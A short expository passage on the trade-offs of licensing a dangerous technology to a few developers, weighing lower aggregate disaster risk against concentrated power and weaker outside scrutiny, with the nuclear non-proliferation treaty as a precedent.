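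Limiting a technology to a few holders also has drawbacks. If 50 developers each had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the total risk of a disaster that year would be 22 percent. Licensing only three would reduce it to 1.5 percent, but would give those three, and the governments that licensed them, great power over everyone else. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge whether the restrictions were still necessary, because most of the experts would work for the licence holders. The five countries that the non-proliferation treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons promised, when they joined, to negotiate towards giving them up, but all five still have them.
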